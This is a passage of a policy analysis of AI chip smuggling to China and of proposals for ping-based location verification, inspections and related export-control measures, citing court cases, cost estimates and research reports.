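| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The agreement between the two groups is weaker support than it looks, since Epoch modelled its vendor calculation on the CNAS one.

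*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a figure of "over 450,000" smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming the estimate behind it. The figure probably comes from Epoch's estimate of 466,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates 452,000, but he counts H100-equivalents. The unit matters when comparing these numbers, because Epoch's 466,000 chips and its 660,000 H100-equivalents are two measures of the same smuggling.

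Even the low end, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for Chinese companies to build nearly three clusters of 100,000 chips, each able to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. In practice, many separate owners hold the smuggled chips, and few of them have enough to attempt a run of that size.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases make up about 90% of the known total, and no court has ruled on either. The larger case involves servers from Supermicro (formally Super Micro Computer). In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China.

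The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that named it as the end user. It says a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

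The group allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to hide that the real servers were missing. Some stood in a rented warehouse when the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors say that before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, came under suspicion because some of its chips were unaccounted for. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch considers it possible that the other 50,000 went to China, but also that none did.

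Officials have confirmed less about Megaspeed than the press has reported. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence of any offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive. But they judged that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. The company says it takes its export control duties seriously and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

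On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors linked the two cases. They accuse Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang (a Supermicro manager in Taiwan) and a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of diverting servers for Megaspeed, its customers and others (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers and used companies he controlled to hide who had ordered them (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, and the other two are fugitives. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

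The link also affects the estimates, because Epoch counted the two cases separately. If all the missing Megaspeed chips were already in the Supermicro total, the known cases would come to about 171,000 H100-equivalents instead of 282,000.

The only plea deal that Epoch cites, in the Hao Global case, covers 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of this total. Courts will take years to test the rest. But a regulator can change a licensing rule without proof beyond reasonable doubt. By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six separate investigations, so these are unlikely to be isolated incidents. The claim of diversion at scale is sound, as long as 660,000 is treated as an estimate.

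### What BIS can see after export

Tao Burga, of the think tank Institute for Progress, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Chip designers often do not know either. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. In December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control, because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer".

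BIS does have some information. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, lists trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

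Most of these methods work only once officials suspect a buyer, and they are slow. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the first charges to mention it came a year and a half after that.

Inspectors who do visit can also be deceived. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines. This resembles the replica scheme that prosecutors later described in the Supermicro case. In a separate case from March 2026, the Justice Department alleges that three people hid the destination of servers meant for China by naming Thai companies as the buyers.

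BIS can therefore see only a few chips after export, and usually late. It has no routine check that would detect a problem with a buyer nobody yet suspects.

### What a location check would add

The most frequently mentioned security feature is ping-based location verification, which estimates a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between it and trusted servers. A replica made from an empty server case would fail this check immediately because it lacks the cryptographic key that each genuine chip uses to prove its identity.

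If the buyer in the Supermicro case had agreed to such a check on every chip once a month, servers that left for China in early May 2025 would have failed or missed the June check. That was two months before the manufacturer's audit and nine months before the first charges. BIS would also have known which chips were missing and who had sold them.

A missed ping check does not prove smuggling, because the chip may be broken or in storage. Chips cannot respond while switched off, so the checks reveal little during shipping. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes combining ping checks with video or on-site inspection. Ping checks would also do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install new firmware.

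Feldgoise expects location checks to give BIS leads to investigate and to make smuggling more expensive, since smugglers would have to pay to get around the checks. He thinks the extra cost would deter some smuggling but calls the amount "unknowable". The case for location checks should therefore rest on detection, because there is no evidence to support a promise of a particular fall in smuggling.

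The value of a location check also depends on where the chip is supposed to be. If a chip is licensed to Malaysia, it is very useful to know that it has left the country. For an H200 licensed to a cloud company in Shanghai, a check that only confirms the chip is in China is of almost no use, because BIS worries that the Chinese armed forces might use it. A military laboratory in the same city could use the chip over the network without moving it.

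### Remote access

A location check cannot detect remote access. It returns the same result for a chip in a Singapore data centre whether the user is in Singapore or Hangzhou. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that such a chip could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

The smuggling estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Epoch counts only chips that physically entered China, so its figure of 660,000 understates the restricted computing power that Chinese companies can use. Better location checks could even increase demand for rented chips, because a company that finds smuggled servers scarcer and more expensive will look for a data centre in another country, where the chips can pass every location check.

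BIS has other ways to deal with rental, chiefly the November 2026 limit on computing power for companies from embargoed countries, but that limit depends on data centres knowing their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a "know your customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, to enforce its existing rules. A licence that requires location checks should therefore also require the operator to identify its large customers. Otherwise it would block one route to restricted chips but leave open rental, which can look legal.

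### Whether BIS would approve more sales

The CAIS Action Fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on chips. It argues that BIS must now choose between restricting exports broadly, which slows smuggling but sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, and approving more exports, which allows more diversion. The group says location checks would let BIS approve more exports with less diversion.

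rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes a similar case from the history of the rules. A ban on sales to China works only if it also covers the countries that smugglers use as stopovers. Partly for this reason, BIS went from restricting a small group of arms-embargoed countries in 2022 to putting some form of restriction on all but 18 countries under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

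Whether this reasoning holds depends on why BIS would refuse a particular sale. BIS extended its licence requirement to Malaysia because of the risk of diversion. For a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese owners, evidence that the chips are still in Malaysia directly addresses that risk, so a location check could reasonably turn a slow review into a quick one. The same applies to the other four countries that BIS added in November 2026.

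Proof of location would not help a Chinese company get a licence for Blackwell chips. BIS presumes denial because it does not want the company to have chips that good. Location matters somewhat more for H200s, which BIS reviews case by case, but officials still need to know who is using the chips and for what. The claim that security features would lead to more approvals is therefore fairly strong for third countries but weak for China.

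The exchange has some precedent. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had licensed exports of Nvidia chips to its data centres in the United Arab Emirates under strict security safeguards. But Microsoft is a large American company with a lot to lose, and BIS may not trust a small operator as much if its only assurance is a location check.

BIS is not obliged to relax its policy once companies have built the features. A chip designer could spend the money and still face the old presumption of denial under new officials. This is the best reason for writing the reward into the licence policy together with the requirement. A general mandate to install location checks would improve BIS's information without committing BIS to offer exporters anything in return.

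Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that location checks make sense only if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips. An administration that mainly wants sales could use a weak security feature to justify exports that would otherwise be hard to defend. BIS should therefore test a feature before deciding how much extra risk it justifies.

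### The direct costs and the larger ones

The direct cost of location checks appears small. According to estimates reported by Transformer, the trusted servers would cost no more than $12.5 million a year. In one smuggling deal, a Chinese customer agreed to pay $120 million for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, running the trusted servers for a year would cost no more than buying 250 chips.

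Lost sales could cost far more than the servers. If a chip designer sells $10 billion of chips a year to buyers who must accept the checks, and loses 1% of those sales to a competitor, its revenue falls by $100 million, eight times the highest estimate for the servers. There is no public estimate of the actual loss. Whether the gains exceed the costs therefore depends mostly on how buyers would react, and most of the industry's objections are also about buyers' reactions.

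### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia objects to functions that would let outsiders control its chips. In 2025 it said that its products contain no back doors (hidden ways into a device) or kill switches (functions that disable a device remotely), and that building them would be a mistake. Its main reason is that hackers and hostile governments could find and use them too.

Critics of chip tracking often cite the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for police to read messages. Security experts warned that it would weaken encryption for everyone, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way around its safeguards.

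Supporters reply that a location check needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. The chip receives a message and returns a signed response, without exposing the data it is processing. The CAIS Action Fund adds that, under the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

This is a good reply for location checks, but it fails for offline licensing, in which a chip needs a renewable signed permit to run at full performance. An American company can decline to renew the permit, so a buyer in Jakarta has good reason to regard it as a kill switch. If BIS announces that it will start with location checks and add permits later, buyers may reject the location checks because they expect the permits to follow. BIS could reduce this problem by stating, when it grants a licence, which functions it will never add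 to chips sold under that licence.

### The industry's doubts and the tracking firms' reply

In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes the letter in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The association and other trade groups had also written to Congress in July 2025 to ask for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

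Its March letter came in the same month as the first Supermicro charges, which strengthened support for the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him something different in private. Newsroom America reports that he recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, Nvidia has not confirmed the account, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is weak evidence by itself.

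In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. This supports the case for tying licences to chip security, and it makes "untested" too strong a word for the basic technique. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, which is fair, because helping an honest customer find its own chips is much easier than finding chips a smuggler is trying to hide. Nobody has shown that the technique works against a determined smuggler across hundreds of thousands of chips.

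Firms that sell tracking technology backed chip security requirements in a June 2026 letter. One such firm, GeoComply, had already urged Congress in *The Chip Security Act* (2026) to make location checks a core part of export controls. These firms know the technology well, but they also stand to profit from the requirements. On its sales page, *Location verification for export controls*, GeoComply invites exporters to book a demonstration.

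Chipmakers and tracking firms have money at stake, so CSET's assessment deserves more weight. Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and ping-based verification were good enough to use now. They also warned that ping-based verification has "serious limitations".

### Lost sales and Chinese chips

Foreign buyers may not want American chips that report their location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. The worst outcome for the United States would be for honest buyers to switch to Huawei while smugglers evade the checks.

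Chinese chips are a limited threat for now. Transformer describes Huawei as far behind American companies in quality and scale. A buyer that needs tens of thousands of leading chips next year has few alternatives to Nvidia and AMD. That could change while a staged licensing scheme is still running.

Buyers' responses will also depend on whether they already need a licence. A German company that can buy H200s without one would gain nothing from a location check and might resent it. Many Thai companies that already face a licence requirement would accept this small technical duty to avoid months of uncertainty. The fear of lost sales is therefore a strong objection to requiring security features on every exported chip, but a much weaker objection to offering easier licences to buyers who accept them.

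### China's reaction to chip tracking

The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 at the end of July 2025. Earlier that month, the White House's AI plan had called on the government to explore location checks, and the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. Transformer concludes that these tracking proposals appear to have fuelled the Chinese authorities' concerns.

Beijing may sincerely fear that Washington could monitor or disable chips in Chinese data centres. It also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, since buyers who avoid the H20 may turn to Huawei. The summons fits both explanations. Within weeks, Reuters reported on hidden trackers, which probably made American assurances that any monitoring would be open and limited less credible.

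Chinese regulators could discourage purchases of chips with location checks, as they discouraged purchases of the H20. But they have much less influence over data centres in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, where most of the benefit of the checks would arise. Designers of a staged scheme should therefore plan for it to work mainly outside China.

### The argument for more inspectors

BIS might do better to spend the money on staff. CSIS asks whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions, and BIS is already short of staff for its existing work. CNAS calculated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement. Inspectors can also question a warehouse manager or notice that a data centre has no power supply, which a ping check cannot do.

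CSET compared physical inspections with ping-based checks in a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios, varying the costs and the number of diverted chips each method would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This strongly supports using ping checks to detect diversion, though building a case takes more than finding a missing chip. Feldgoise recommends keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on what the checks reveal.

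The replica servers suggest the same division of work between remote checks and inspectors. An inspector with a list of serial numbers and an afternoon in a warehouse can miss thousands of fakes. If the inspector already knows which 3,000 chips have not responded to remote checks for two months, they can ask the owner to switch those chips on.

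## Verifying where a chip is

BIS can rely on a remote location check only if smugglers find it hard to fake. Ping-based location verification is hard to fake mainly because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message from Singapore within two milliseconds, it cannot be in China, whatever address its owner has given. The method is cheap, and chips already on sale have most of what it needs. But it can place a chip only within a region, and a skilled opponent may be able to attack it.

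### How a reply time limits distance

One check takes four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and uses the matching public key to confirm that this particular chip produced the signature.
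4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the random number is new each time, a recording of an old reply is useless.

For the last step, call the distance d, the signal's top speed v and the measured time t. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so it travels at least 2d. In time t it can travel no farther than v × t. Therefore 2d ≤ v × t, which gives

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2.

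Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 2 ÷ 2 = 300 km away. The same formula gives the fastest possible reply from other places:

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | At the speed of light | Through optical fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
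| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 2.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Sanya, on China's Hainan island | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |

A reply from a chip in Shenzhen takes at least about 17 milliseconds, so a chip that replies in 2 milliseconds cannot be there. Hainan is the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, so a regulator could accept any reply faster than 13 milliseconds as proof that a chip is outside mainland China.

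The fibre column uses a speed of 200 km per millisecond, the figure in the LessWrong post *AI compute governance*. Most internet traffic travels through fibre, so that speed would give a tighter limit. A cautious regulator should still use the speed of light, because some radio links are faster than fibre.

The measured time includes the chip's calculation, and each millisecond of calculation adds 150 km to the distance limit. This error can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so it never clears a chip that is in China. But a full digital signature can take several milliseconds on a small security processor, which is too slow for a test that needs a reply within 2 milliseconds. Designers can avoid this by having the chip first send a quick answer, calculated from a secret it shares with the server, and then sign a record of the exchange.

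A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from a chip in its permitted location on a congested network. Congestion only adds delay, so the server can send twenty challenges and keep the fastest reply. If even that reply is too slow, the server can't confirm that the chip is nearby, but this doesn't show that the chip is in China.

### Borders and the spacing of servers

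Checking whether a chip has left Singapore for China is easy because China is far away. BIS could not use the same check to tell whether a chip had left for Malaysia, because Johor Bahru is just across a narrow strait and a chip there could respond almost as quickly as one in Singapore.

Location is harder to verify at sites close to China for the same reason. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from the Chinese border, so only a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds proves that a chip near a Hanoi server is in Vietnam. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to cross a 15 km city and return. Switches, cable detours and the chip's own calculation therefore take up most of the response time, and a chip that really is in Hanoi can easily miss the limit.

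To show how close a server must be to the chip, *AI compute governance* assumes that a real network takes 0.03 milliseconds for each kilometre of the round trip, nine times as long as light in a vacuum. If the border is 900 km from the server, light needs 6 milliseconds to get there and back, so the server accepts only replies faster than that. On a real network, an honest chip can meet this limit only if it is within 100 km of the server. The server must therefore be about nine times closer to the chip than to the border, which for a data centre in Hanoi means within about 14 km of it.

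BIS can compare this ratio with its list of licensed sites to see where new servers are needed. It may also decide that some sites are too close to a border to be verified by pings alone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining several kinds of evidence for chips near countries under export controls.

Adding more servers also narrows the area. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. Some methods go further and estimate the most likely position from typical network delays. A 2022 method by Kohls and Diaz does this with gradient descent, which adjusts a guess step by step until it best fits the measurements. Its median error is under 100 km, small enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. But the estimate depends on assumptions about the network, while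 the distance limit depends only on the speed of light. A regulator should know whether a check gave an estimate or a distance limit before using it to refuse a licence or open a case.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the narrower problem of confirming that it is not in a restricted country. It estimates that timing methods are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the servers. It describes the general problem as unsolved, but argues that chips should probably have the narrower check as soon as possible.

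Even the narrower check needs a register of chips, with serial numbers, owners and declared locations. Without one, nobody would notice a chip that never answers. Mobile phone networks keep a comparable register of handsets and can refuse service to those listed as stolen. A register also lets the server compare each chip's response times with its earlier ones. If a chip has answered in 3 milliseconds for a year and then starts to take 9, someone may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider.

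### The other methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared the options in their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, the method should let an outsider confirm the result, be precise enough to reveal a violation, be hard for a dishonest owner to fake, and let BIS repeat the check whenever it needs to.

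Every method except pings and physical inspections fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The accuracy figures below come from IAPS.

| Method | What BIS learns | Main weakness | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | Region, to within 10–1,000 km | Works only when the chip is on and connected | Yes |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | Cost, and replicas | Yes |
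| Satellite positioning | Position, to within 3–100 m | Poor reception indoors, and easy to fake | No |
| Network mapping | Position, to within 50–500 m in cities | Relies on insecure public networks | No |
| Inventory software | What the owner's system records | The owner controls the system | No |
| Video inspection | A live view of the racks | Staged or AI-generated footage | No |
| Mail-in inspection | Whether chosen chips arrive on time | Replicas and swapped labels | No |

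The most precise ways to locate a chip are among the least trustworthy. Satellite positioning can find a phone to within a few metres, but a chip inside a steel rack in a windowless building may receive no signal, and IAPS estimates that faking a signal costs about $200. Network mapping locates a chip from nearby phone masts, wifi routers or internet addresses. It would usually require an antenna on the chip, and the public systems it relies on were not designed to withstand a dishonest user. These methods suit a company that wants to find its own equipment.

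Inventory software has the same limitation. A data centre operator already needs to know which chips it has and whether they work, so the records exist at no cost to BIS, but they are reliable only if the operator is honest.

#### Physical inspections

Before a visit, the owner sends the inspectors its licence, floor plan and list of serial numbers. The inspectors check a random sample of chips against the list, photograph them and file a report. Avellar points out that BIS often has no good list of its own to check against, because its records show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many it holds now. The exception is data centres with validated end user status, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

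Besides the use of replica servers, prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors can guard against both by getting the names of company representatives in advance, and by asking staff to switch on a sample of the chips and produce a cryptographic attestation from each, which a replica cannot do. The inspection then relies on the same keys as a ping check, but a person in the room can see which machine responds.

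BIS does not have enough inspectors to carry out inspections everywhere. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar expects the agency's resources to fall short even with that money. Inspections are therefore best used for large or suspicious buyers.

#### Video inspections

Arms inspectors have long used cameras to avoid constant travel. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident cases, and United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands in Iraq. For chips, an auditor could watch footage from fixed cameras or direct an employee carrying a portable camera through the data centre.

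AI now makes a video feed easier to fake. Avellar recommends cameras with their own cryptographic identity, placed so that each is in view of another, and surprise instructions such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. These measures would make deception harder, but AI-generated video keeps improving, and checks that work one year may not work the next. CSET's decision to leave video off its list of approved methods looks right for now.

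In the 1980s the atomic energy agency concentrated on facilities governments had declared, which is partly why it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector who confirms 3,000 chips at a declared site learns nothing about chips the company keeps elsewhere, so the count has to match the total that BIS licensed.

#### Mail-in inspections

In a mail-in inspection, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Avellar rates the method as highly effective, but CSET found it not secure enough, and both can be partly right. A company that has sold thousands of chips will struggle to produce the ones BIS asks for. But embassy staff would need training to spot a replica or a swapped label, and the deadline barely limits how far away the chips can be, since air freight can cross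 Asia overnight.

If a share f of a company's chips is missing, a request for n randomly chosen chips includes at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 5% of a company's 10,000 chips are missing, BIS would have to request 59 to have a 95% chance of including a missing one. If 1% are missing, it would have to request about 300.

A single request to mail in 59 chips would more than double the yearly replacement work of a company with 10,000. Avellar argues that returns would add little to a data centre's ordinary maintenance, but cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be 45 chips for a company that size. Mail-in checks are therefore more practical as an occasional test of suspicious buyers than as a routine duty.

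### What the checks cost

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET therefore favours pings with a small number of physical inspections.

A rough calculation, with invented chip counts and an invented inspection cost, helps to explain the result. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. If two million exported chips used the larger network, a year of checks, as often as BIS wanted, would cost $6.25 per chip. If an inspection cost $30,000, a one-day check would cost $10 per chip at a site with 3,000 chips and nearly $470 per chip at a site with 64.

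The advantage shrinks if few chips use the servers, because the total cost of the servers stays about the same. With 100,000 chips, the larger network would cost $125 per chip. A pilot with one cautious buyer could therefore make pings look expensive, even if they would cost little per chip across the whole market.

CSET's result held in every scenario, so it does not depend on a single assumption about prices, but it holds only within the ranges CSET tested. The value of ping checks also depends on how often a diverted chip would fail one, which nobody has measured against smugglers trying to pass. If many smugglers could pass, the checks would find fewer diverted chips for the same money.

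Published cost estimates have also risen. IAPS originally estimated that a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. At $25,000 per server a year, that would pay for only ten servers for four years, which might be enough for a trial in Southeast Asia but not for a worldwide network. Avellar allows up to $1 million for the firmware and counts the servers separately.

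### What existing chips can do

Nvidia built most of the necessary hardware for another purpose. Its confidential computing feature, first offered on the H100, protects a customer's data from the owner of the server that processes it. The customer must be able to confirm that the chip is genuine, so each chip contains a unique key and can produce an attestation. A ping check also needs the chip to produce an attestation, and adds a timer at the other end.

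IAPS thinks timing checks probably need no new hardware. The designer would have to write a firmware update that protects the key, answers challenges and keeps this function separate from the rest of the chip. Transformer reports that engineers have already made a basic version work on H100s, using Google Cloud servers. The demonstration showed that existing chips can answer challenges and that the reply times are useful. It did not test the system against an owner trying to deceive it.

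Nvidia's own version of location verification is its Fleet Intelligence software of December 2025. The location check uses the confidential computing feature, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Avellar adds that the check measures delays in communication with servers run by Nvidia and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

Nvidia published details that December showing that the software was voluntary, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The company had called it a "customer-installed software agent", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Smugglers will not install it, so to use it for export control, BIS would have to make it compulsory for licensed chips, and someone would have to report the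 chips that stop responding. Leaving the servers entirely to Nvidia would also be unwise, because the company has little commercial reason to discover that its customers are reselling chips.

Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia fits this evidence. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the statement he describes goes further than anything Nvidia has said publicly. Foster did not ask why Nvidia was not already using such tools voluntarily.

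Nvidia now mostly argues in public that location verification is unnecessary. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review asked whether the fleet software could prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's central estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power.

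Tech Policy Press raises a different objection, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because owners install chips inside servers in opaque, many-layered data centres. These layers matter little for a ping check, because a chip identifies itself with its own key whichever server it is in, as long as a message can reach it. BIS also does not need to know where every chip is at every moment. If five million chips each answered one challenge a day, the network would handle about 58 challenges per second, which is a trivial load. It would be harder to keep the register accurate as owners sell, repair and scrap their chips.

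Most of this evidence concerns recent Nvidia chips. A rule covering every advanced AI chip would also apply to AMD and to companies that design chips for their own data centres, so BIS should ask each of them for a demonstration before setting a deadline. The Chip Security Act allows this because it calls for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. But the bill would also accept facility inspections or a company's own statements about where its chips are. Those statements would fail CSET's test of security because smugglers could make false ones.

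### Weaknesses of ping checks

A ping check assumes that the key is still inside the chip, that the servers are trustworthy, and that the reply time reflects the real distance. A capable opponent can attack each of these assumptions.

The key is the most serious concern, because the distance limit applies to whatever device holds it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them, and their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. That is promising, but a national system would have to distinguish millions of chips, even as they age and their temperature changes. Until someone shows that the method can do this, the security of the check depends on how well the designer protects the key.

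Owners also control their own networks, so they have some influence over timing. They can easily add delay, but this only makes a chip look farther away, so it cannot help a chip in China pass the check. According to AI Frontiers, manipulation also tends to produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. Making a distant chip look closer is much harder, because signals cannot travel faster than light. But if a regulator assumes that networks are slower than they could be, an opponent with a faster network can make a chip look closer than it is. This is another reason to base the legal test on the speed of light.

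An opponent who took control of a trusted server could falsify its measurements directly. BIS can limit the damage by using several servers with different owners and investigating when their results conflict.

IAPS expects that timing checks combined with a register would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state opponents. The known smuggling cases mostly involve traders who used false paperwork, fake labels and front companies, and these checks would be a serious obstacle for them. Chinese intelligence agencies have far more technical skill, and BIS should not assume that timing checks would stop an operation they supported.

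Pings also give no warning while chips are in boxes. Chip companies once had employees follow a shipment from the factory to its destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, but that is too expensive for millions of chips. The trackers that American officials have hidden in some shipments help only when the officials already suspect a buyer. For other buyers, BIS can require a first ping soon after delivery, so that a stolen shipment is noticed within weeks.

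### Privacy and security for the data centre

A reply to a ping reveals the chip's rough location but none of the data it is processing. The CAIS Action Fund argues that this is less intrusive than the information chip operators already collect, such as each chip's temperature and power use. That comparison is fair for a single chip, but operators collect those readings about their own equipment, whereas a location check sends information to someone else.

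The bigger privacy risk comes from the register. A complete list of who owns how many chips, and where, would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. A government that buys chips for its own ministries may not want the United States to have that list. BIS does not need most of the detail for routine checks. The servers could report only whether each chip passed, and an independent body could hold the exact addresses and release them when a chip fails.

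IAPS says its proposal would not permit "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because owners would use the checks to make claims about their own chips. This holds if owners can choose whether to respond to a check. If a licence requires them to respond, BIS should describe the check to buyers as narrowly limited monitoring.

Every new function in firmware can also contain mistakes that hackers exploit. Accepting messages from outside gives them another way to attack a chip, so designers would keep the location function separate from the chip's main memory and calculations. Data centres that handle sensitive work often disconnect their chips from the internet entirely. They could pass challenges through a guarded gateway, but a millisecond of added delay would increase the distance limit by 150 km, which would make the check fail in Hanoi but make no difference in Singapore.

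Buyers also have to trust that the firmware does nothing beyond checking location. The security expert Schneier (2025) records in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's internet regulator complained in 2025 of remote shutdown as well as location tracking. A buyer cannot confirm from a company's assurances that the firmware has no shutdown function. Chip designers could publish the protocol and let independent laboratories, including some outside the United States, examine the firmware. Each later update would need the same examination, because a designer that can add a location check by update could add a shutdown function the same way.

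## Features that restrict how a chip can be used

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but it cannot stop the chip from working or show what anyone is doing with it. In October 2023, BIS invited designs for features that would go further by limiting the training of large AI models, and said it could exempt chips with such features from the control entries, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). In January 2024, RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, published a report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on designs that might qualify for such an exemption. Most later proposals build on this report.

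New firmware could add some of these features within about a year. Protecting them against an owner with a well-equipped laboratory would take several years and new hardware, and engineers have done little testing of such protection on AI chips.

### Attestation of firmware and workload

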